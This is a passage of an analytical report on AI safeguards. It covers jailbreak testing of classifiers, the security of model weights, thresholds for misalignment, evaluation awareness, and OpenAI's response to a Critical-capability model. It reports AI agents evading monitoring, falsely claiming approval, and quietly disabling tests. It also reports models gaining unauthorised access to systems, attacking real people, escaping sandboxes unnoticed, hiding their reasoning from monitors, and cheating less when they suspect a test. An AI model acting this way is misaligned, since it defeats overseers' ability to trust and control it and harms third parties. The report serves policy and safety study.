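| System | High-risk weaknesses found | Red-team attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Added computing cost (original = 100) | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
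| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and hard to dispute. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to computing, which removes a commercial reason for leaving such classifiers out. The gain in robustness is less certain because it depends on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts. At the original system's rate, that many attempts would have turned up about four, so luck could explain part of the difference. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the version of the original system that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison refused only 0.073% of requests, and the fall from that rate is about a third.

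Red teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Bug bounty participants had also found none for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty broke that version with substantial effort and automated tools.

Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An amateur who can't tell good instructions from bad ones would gain much less from a model weakened this way. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that weakens the model less.

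### What independent testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes progress between two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that unlocked answers about biological misuse on the older model, but the newer one took an expert more than seven hours and required a new attack.

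This progress is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that UK AISI's red team, which Davies leads, took about five hours to unlock biological misuse and ten minutes to unlock other harmful content. Models also do not become harder to break simply by becoming more capable. The institute found almost no relationship between models' scores on a science benchmark and their resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Resistance seems to depend on how much work the developer puts into defending a particular model against a particular kind of request.

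UK AISI's testers had access that most attackers lack, so the hours they needed are not an estimate of how long a criminal would take. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, the monitoring models' written reasoning, and the option of having individual layers of the safeguards switched off. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. However, skilled attackers' methods can be automated. In February 2026 UK AISI announced what it believes was the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. An attacker using it needs to see only whether the system blocked a message.

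Cybersecurity safeguards have done worse than biological ones. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many steps.

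The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, so the damage to ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured does not protect against every jailbreak. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI has since reported that a later model, Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

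FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures robustness by estimating how much money an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal attack, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one field. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the toolkit. The toolkit breaks known jailbreaks into parts, recombines them automatically and tries the results on different models under the same conditions.

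| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Many | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Many | $58 across all fields tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed FAR.AI's test, although UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of its testing. These results are compatible because FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker who recombines existing techniques, while UK AISI's experts develop new techniques. FAR.AI also deliberately held some attacks back. A model can be well protected against low-effort attackers and still be broken by experts within hours. FAR.AI itself warns that a clean result does not guarantee safety.

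Google DeepMind has detailed misuse rules, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards could still be broken for under $300, which suggests that a safety framework is not a reliable sign of strong safeguards. This doesn't show that the company violated its framework, because the rules apply only to models that have reached a threshold and don't specify a numerical level of robustness. But FAR.AI found that every weakness involved a known class of attack, and that other developers were already using defences against all of them. On this evidence, a safeguard's strength depends more on how much a developer invests in it than on whether a framework requires it.

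Testing for universal jailbreaks also leaves out attacks that work only occasionally. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), automated attackers tried to get two Anthropic models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and a panel of three other models checked each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request barely worked any more, but attacks that adapted to the model's responses still succeeded on a minority of requests.

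Universal jailbreaks are a sensible thing to measure for biological weapons, the threat Anthropic had in mind in 2025, but they fit cyberattacks less well. Someone developing a biological weapon needs dependable help over a long project, so an occasional successful jailbreak may matter little, while a hacker might need only one working exploit. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged jailbreak limited to a narrow cyber task led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

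The strongest argument for these imperfect safeguards is that they give governments and defenders time to prepare. UK AISI points out that any given capability gets cheaper to build, so less careful developers will eventually offer it without protection. Good safeguards on the leading models delay that unprotected access. A classifier that an expert can break in seven hours may still provide this delay if most people who would misuse the model can't break it. FAR.AI's comparison limits the argument, though, because an attacker who fails with one model can try another.

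### Vetted users

Classifiers can't always tell a vaccine researcher from someone who wants to cause an outbreak, because the two may ask the same question. Anthropic therefore exempts some organisations from particular classifiers, after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed the usage policy. It keeps monitoring them and can switch the classifiers back on.

Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, describes a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. It gives a less restricted version of Astra to vetted security researchers, cyber defence organisations and people who maintain critical infrastructure. Such programmes matter more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a defender looking for a flaw to repair does much the same work as an attacker. A classifier strict enough to stop the attacker would also stop the defender. UK AISI suggests that misuse may therefore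 be easier to block in areas with few legitimate uses.

A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, seems to affect legitimate users very little on average, but most of the wrongful refusals probably fall on biologists and chemists, because other users hardly ever trigger a classifier for biological weapons. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a conventional classifier did. Exemptions help some of these scientists, but Anthropic grants them to organisations with which it already has a relationship. A student, an independent researcher or a new laboratory would find it hard to qualify, however harmless their work.

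Vetting also creates a new target, because someone who steals an exempt organisation's login, or who works there and has bad intentions, doesn't have to get past the classifier. Continued monitoring is supposed to catch this. Outside testers can measure how often a classifier fails, but only the developer can count how often its vetting does. Anthropic's description of its programme sets out who can qualify but doesn't give figures for how many organisations have exemptions, how many it has turned down or how often it has found abuse, so outsiders can't judge whether the monitoring works.

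### Protecting the weights

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give an idea of what a thief could do with a stolen model. UK AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove these models' refusal training, users can disable the extra monitors, and the developer can't patch a weakness after release.

The usual measure of protection comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand.

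| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Use in the developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Starting point for Google DeepMind's Level 2+ |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders | Google DeepMind's recommendation for models that have substantially sped up AI progress |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers | Google DeepMind's recommendation for models that can automate its research teams; Anthropic's for the whole industry, for new kinds of weapon and automated research |
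| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | None |

Google DeepMind recommends its own Security Level 2+ for models that reach a Critical level for misuse. This level adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals to RAND's Level 2. These may include a dedicated insider-threat team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock searches for intruders. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this a welcome change, since earlier versions recommended only Level 2.

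Google DeepMind stops there because it considers the people who would gain most from help with a biological weapon unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. This overlooks the possibility that a more capable thief could steal the weights and then publish or sell them, though the company acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but it judges that automated defences could limit the harm and that tighter security would slow innovation too much.

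Even the stated level is less strict than it sounds. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the concrete measures RAND lists, because, it says, RAND does not offer them as a compliance standard. An auditor checking whether a model was at Level 2+ would therefore have no fixed list to use. Google DeepMind can also accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

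Anthropic does not assign ASL-3 a RAND security level, but the attackers it names are close to those in RAND's Level 3. They include organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. The standard excludes states that specifically target the company and, since a change in May 2025, employees with access to systems that process the weights. OpenAI uses its own "High" standard. For Astra, it added stricter isolation and encrypted the saved copies of the model.

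Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. They include the temporary access and second-person approval it had planned, and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large files, a low enough limit would make them slow to steal. For example, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days if only one megabyte could leave each second, which would give the company time to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic called its limit preliminary and said it expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult only later.

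Outsiders can verify some of Anthropic's security measures. The company holds common security certifications, such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which required audits, and 5.2% of its staff work in security or related roles, within the expected 5–10%. But the certifications cover security management in general and the staffing figure measures effort, so neither shows that a criminal group would fail to steal the model weights. Hired specialists simulate such attacks, and the ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to share audit findings with its own management, but not with the public. Outsiders can test for jailbreaks and publish the results without the developer's agreement, but testing weight security without that agreement would usually be illegal.

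A break-in elsewhere in the company would not settle the question either. Anthropic treats the weights as a separate asset from customer data and applies the ASL-3 controls specifically to them, so an intruder could reach customer records without gaining access to the weights. Such a break-in could still be a first step towards them. Anthropic's threat model for weight theft includes attacks through outside suppliers and attempts to turn limited access into wider access. Version 3.4 of its policy recommends central control of third-party applications as a precaution against opportunistic theft.

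### What makes a safeguard concrete

A misuse safeguard can reasonably be called concrete if the developer has specified what it must stop and someone can test whether it does. Anthropic's biological classifiers fit this description well because they have a written list of forbidden content, a defined kind of failure and a set of questions for testers to try. Independent researchers have attacked systems like them and published how long it took or what it would cost. When testers get past a safeguard, the developer learns what to repair.

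By this standard, the safeguards differ a good deal. Vetting programmes have stated criteria but no public results. For weight security, developers name the attackers they defend against and list many controls, but the tests that would matter most take place in private. Even for classifiers, the frameworks set no pass mark, so a result of seven hours or $14,000 doesn't settle whether a model is safe enough to release. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for the industry, based on defences that developers already use. It comes closest to an outside test that a model can fail, but it doesn't estimate how much protection a given danger requires.

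Misuse safeguards can be concrete and still fail regularly. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, and Anthropic said when it activated ASL-3 that its first version would almost certainly be imperfect. Critics can fairly ask for misalignment safeguards that are as well specified and testable as the best misuse classifiers, but they would be wrong to assume that such safeguards have brought the risk of misuse under control.

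## Whether misalignment safeguards can be tied to a measurable threshold

A misalignment safeguard as concrete as the best misuse classifiers would need one number for when the developer must have it and another for the result it must achieve. Critics who assume that developers chose not to write such numbers are partly right. Developers can already measure when a model has become capable enough to worry about, and they could set a minimum standard for the monitors and sandboxes that contain it. But those who think the science is too young are also partly right, because developers can't yet set a useful pass mark for the model's own tendencies. A model can behave well in thousands of tests and still fail in use, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

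### Why capability thresholds suit misuse

For misuse, a developer can assume the attacker has a motive and test only whether the model provides the skill the attacker lacks. Shah and colleagues also suggest forecasting when a model will reach the threshold, so that the safeguards are ready in time.

The amount of dangerous help a person can extract from a model shows when the developer needs a safeguard. Once the safeguard is in place, a red team can attack it and measure the same quantity to see whether it works.

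Harm from misalignment depends on both the model's skill and its motive. A model that could deceive its monitors but never tries to does no harm, and one that tries without the skill will probably get caught. A low score on a capability test is therefore reassuring and a high score is a reason to worry, but neither shows whether alignment training succeeded. That training is meant to change what a model does with its abilities and leaves the abilities in place, so a perfectly aligned model could score as high on a test of stealth as a hostile one.

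Misuse thresholds also rely on the model making an effort, because they are measured with capability tests. A model that deliberately underperformed on a biology exam would make such a threshold useless. Developers can counter this by training the model to do its best on the test, or by comparing its score with its performance in ordinary work.

### What the candidate triggers measure

Developers have proposed several triggers for misalignment safeguards, and most of them measure how much damage a misaligned model could do.

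| Candidate trigger | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness | Whether a model can work out its circumstances and get around basic oversight | Whether it would |
| Google DeepMind: accelerated or automated AI research | How much models have sped up AI progress, or whether they can replace a research team | Whether the models doing the research are trustworthy |
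| Anthropic: high-stakes use | How heavily the company relies on AI systems with wide access and some capacity for subterfuge | How much reliance is "heavy", and how much capacity is "some" |
| Anthropic: automated research | Whether models could replace all research staff at similar cost, or AI progress has doubled | How fast progress would have been without AI |
| Measured propensity | How often a model misbehaves in tests or real use | Rare failures, and situations that nobody sampled |

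The stealth level is the closest to the danger, but Google DeepMind defines it by what the company can no longer rule out and does not tie it to a score on any test of instrumental reasoning.

Suitable tests exist. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) presents five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. It argues that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. None of the models tested in 2025 showed a worrying level of either ability. Google DeepMind could have written a score on these tests into its framework as a trigger, but has not yet done so. The trigger would be rough, because a model can pass the tests without being dangerous, but the misuse thresholds are rough in the same way.

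The research triggers are easier to observe. To judge whether a model can do dangerous biology, a developer has to allow for outsiders who might put much more effort into drawing out its abilities. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence. The drawback is that a model reaches the acceleration level only when it "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, so by then the company already depends on it.

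Anthropic's version shows how hard it is to apply even an observable trigger. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the model was well below the company's human researchers and that its effect on research speed was in line with existing trends. In November, Anthropic again concluded, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, that the threshold had not been met. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of AI progress, which may not be quite the same quantity, but an estimate with that range can't settle whether a company has passed 2. That same week, in the filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold.

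Anthropic's high-stakes trigger has an advantage over the others because it depends largely on the company's own conduct. An auditor could check which AI systems can change critical code or read sensitive files, and how much of the company's work passes through them, without the model's cooperation. If Anthropic replaced "heavy" and "some" with definite amounts, this could be the most practical trigger in the table.

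Propensity is the obvious thing to measure, and researchers can measure it when misbehaviour is common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Around 2% of sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and around 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely reported that a reviewing agent had approved it. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test, then quietly disabled it.

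Two percent of 8,600 is about 170 sessions. If the sessions were independent and the classification accurate, the true rate would probably be between 1.7% and 2.3%. That is precise enough for a developer to promise to restrict its coding agents whenever severe monitor evasion exceeded a stated rate. But such a rule would control frequent, moderately harmful behaviour, while the frameworks mainly address failures that might happen only once.

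### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a model has an unknown chance *p* of misbehaving seriously on any one task. The chance that it completes *n* independent tests without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the model then performs, for example, a million tasks a day, that bound allows up to 1,000 failures a day.

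If the model suspects a test in 96% of the 3,000 cases and the developer trusts only the other 120, the bound rises to 3/120, or 2.5%, which would allow up to 25,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three million trusted tests without a failure, which would mean running 75 million tests if it could trust only 4% of them.

These figures are illustrative. Discarding every case in which the model suspected a test is harsh, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The true failure rate may also be zero. But the calculation is too generous in assuming that the tests are independent and resemble real work. A thousand variations on one scenario provide much less information than a thousand unrelated tasks.

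Incidents at Anthropic illustrate how a rare failure can escape notice. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. A random sample of 3,000 of those transcripts would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the three.

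The first scan missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In all four, Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The one-in-47,000 rate doesn't show how often Claude would do this elsewhere, because the failures depended on an unusual situation that nobody had meant to create, and an average over ordinary tests contains almost no information about such situations.

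The best misuse classifiers also fail too rarely for precise estimates of their failure rates. But a red team can concentrate on the attacks most likely to work, and a classifier doesn't become stricter when a tester is using it.

### What is known about evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) reported that it had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Evidence from later that year is stronger but mixed.

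UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, presents results from the institute's tests of models before release. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives the figure used above, that in 96% of runs of one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A model that considers whether it is being evaluated does not necessarily believe that it is, and a careful person given an odd task might also wonder whether it was a test.

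Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November used a stricter measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

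The 43% is more troubling than the 96% because it concerns choices. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A reader could mostly ignore the figure if the affected choices were harmless, but if the model was declining to cheat only because it expected someone to check, the audit would have overstated how well the model behaves. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges as one limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.

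A small experiment on the same underlying model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Telling Fable 5.1 the same thing barely changed its rate, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and reports the comparison for only one environment. Across peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, much less than earlier models such as Opus 5.5, which cheated in roughly 30%. The newer model may be more honest, but its test results are harder to interpret.

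OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was measuring. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the test's objective shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

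These findings may fit together, because the line that peralice added identified behaviour as what was being measured, which is close to stating the objective. If so, the share of runs in which a model suspects a test is the wrong number to use in a rule, and developers should pay more attention to what the model thinks the test is for. It also means that subtracting a fixed amount from every result cannot correct for evaluation awareness, since the direction of the error varies across models and tests.

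A mistaken belief about a test can also make a model more dangerous. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

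With today's methods, their recommendation could become a rule that bad test results require a developer to tighten its safeguards, but good results alone don't allow it to loosen them. Google DeepMind's current framework permits something close to the reverse at the stealth level, where the company may accept the risk because it judges a model very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. That judgment relies on the kind of evidence that evaluation awareness weakens most.

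### Making tests more realistic

If models behave differently in tests, developers can build tests that look like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from June 2026, takes real conversations from a recent product, removes identifying details, and has the new model respond to them before release. This should catch new kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. Using prompts written by real users also gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

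Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method with public ones. It took about 100,000 conversations from a collection called WildChat and had five of its models write a new final answer to each. An AI judge graded the answers in 19 categories of misalignment and other safety problems, and OpenAI compared the results with its best estimates of how often each problem occurred in real use. The comparison matters because people now use AI quite differently than when many of those conversations took place.

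Replaying past usage works best when a new model will do roughly the same work as the old one. It is less informative when a model is about to receive much wider access, which is when a misalignment threshold matters most. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that developers need to check any measure of a test's realism against behaviour in deployment, which they can't observe beforehand. It adds that a robust measure of realism would solve a good part of the alignment problem, since developers could use it to build extremely realistic tests. If so, developers can't set a pass mark for propensity until they have done much of the research it was supposed to make unnecessary.

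### Interpretability as a correction

Interpretability researchers can estimate how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. They find a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and measure the behaviour again. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's results from doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed a pattern linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

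*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar finding from the system card of a later Anthropic model. Suppressing one pattern moderately increased the model's rate of misaligned behaviour. The rate was then higher than those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 without suppression, but still lower than that of Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the other patterns Anthropic tried, or random ones used as controls, had much smaller effects.

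The second result is mildly reassuring, because the behaviour got worse without collapsing. But the result depended heavily on which pattern the researchers chose, and they can't be sure they found the one that matters most. Suppressing part of a model's internal activity may also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. The evidence is therefore too uncertain to support a claim that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in a million. It would support a more modest requirement that developers report misbehaviour both with and without suppression and use the worse figure in their risk assessments. That would address much of cheema's complaint.

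### When inability arguments expire

Anthropic's August Risk Report begins with an inability argument, and the first limitation it lists is that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

Such arguments often assume that a model has to write out its reasoning to do anything complicated, which allows a monitor to read it. UK AISI's results suggest that this assumption is weakening. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figure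 for how often models do this without instructions.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, says that some properties that make monitoring work are weakening faster than the researchers expected. They had warned of the trend in May. Developers report something similar. Google DeepMind, for example, acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. UK AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Inability arguments are therefore failing first for simpler kinds of harm.

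The argument from inability weakens gradually, which makes it awkward for a developer to decide when it no longer holds, because a finished model will usually be waiting for release. A framework could settle this in advance by setting a limit above which the developer may no longer rely on inability. The limit could be a score on tests like those of Phuong and colleagues, or a level of difficulty for problems the model solves without written reasoning. Developers could adopt such a measurable threshold now, though they would also need to watch what the model does in ordinary work, because it might deliberately score low.

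### A pass mark for containment

Once a model has the skill, the developer can still test the safeguards around it. UK AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model tested, which the institute identifies only by the code name Derwent. The monitor caught nearly all attempts where escape required the most complex actions.

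Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of runs. It escaped unnoticed in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs. The 45% is the better figure for judging a safeguard, because a sandbox should hold a model that does try to escape. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, in a deliberately weak environment, so neither figure describes the controls at any company. The figures do show that the strength of a containment measure can be expressed as a percentage.

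A developer could therefore promise that its deployed controls will catch, for example, 99% of staged attempts by its most capable model. In the earlier example, controls that missed 1% would leave 10 of 1,000 possible failures a day unnoticed, or 250 of 25,000. OpenAI's framework already lists this kind of test, so OpenAI could publish a required catch rate for containment but has chosen not to.

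Such a standard would need frequent retesting, since the jump from under 15% to 45% shows how quickly a result can go out of date. The standard would also miss harm that a model does through its assigned work. Anthropic's Risk Report treats diffuse sandbagging, deliberately poor work spread across many tasks, as a separate problem. A sandbox can't stop a research assistant from being subtly unhelpful, and a monitor may have trouble telling that apart from ordinary mistakes.

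### Safety cases without a fixed pass mark

The remaining option is to require an argument instead of a single number. Google DeepMind does this at its Critical levels for AI research, and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic does this in its Risk Report, where it describes its confidence in each claim with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

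A safety case can draw on evidence that behavioural tests can't provide. Anthropic supports its claim about undetected, pervasive misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Evaluation awareness weakens the alignment assessment most and affects the review of training less. However, Anthropic considers the experiments and the review each to be evidence that such misalignment is only "somewhat unlikely", so its overall conclusion relies a good deal on the evidence that evaluation awareness affects more.

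Readers also can't easily tell what would have changed the conclusion. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each risk and then decides by "vibes", although he thinks the decisions are usually good and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. He makes the same complaint about biological weapons and wants Anthropic to explain what higher score would have triggered the next threshold. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report, so the reviewers could examine the argument more easily than the evidence.

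Flexibility has already proved useful once. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. A company that looked only at a fixed test score might have had no reason to change its rating. But Anthropic's policy does not require an automatic halt when the rating worsens. A developer that prefers judgment to a fixed threshold could at least specify in advance the kinds of incident, the monitor's miss rate or the rise in misbehaviour under suppression that would oblige it to restrict a model until it had a new argument.

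## What OpenAI did when a model crossed its Critical threshold

Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to deal with both a serious safety incident and a model near its highest capability threshold. No other episode comes as close to testing the three views. OpenAI had a written rule for the threshold but had not yet worked out the safeguards the rule required.

### From the incident to the release

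According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that models under internal evaluation had left their test environment and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

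OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and frontier training runs, which it considered its riskiest work, but had not extended this monitoring to every run in which a model used tools. It later tested the safeguards used on its released products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an earlier case in which another model, trained for long tasks, took unwanted actions during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed these failures. The company paused access to the model, although no capability threshold was involved. It then built new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and restored limited access.

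Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all work on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, including some of Astra's training, while it strengthened its research systems and tested them by attacking them.

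On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. It announced this the next day. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

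On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Anthropic told Axios at the time that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, but a few months later it paused the general release of new advanced models.

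OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. When it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical.

The Critical rating required judgment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours in the company's own trials, where experts supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas about how to proceed. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened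 target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue against a Critical rating, but it chose the more cautious interpretation.

### What the framework had left open

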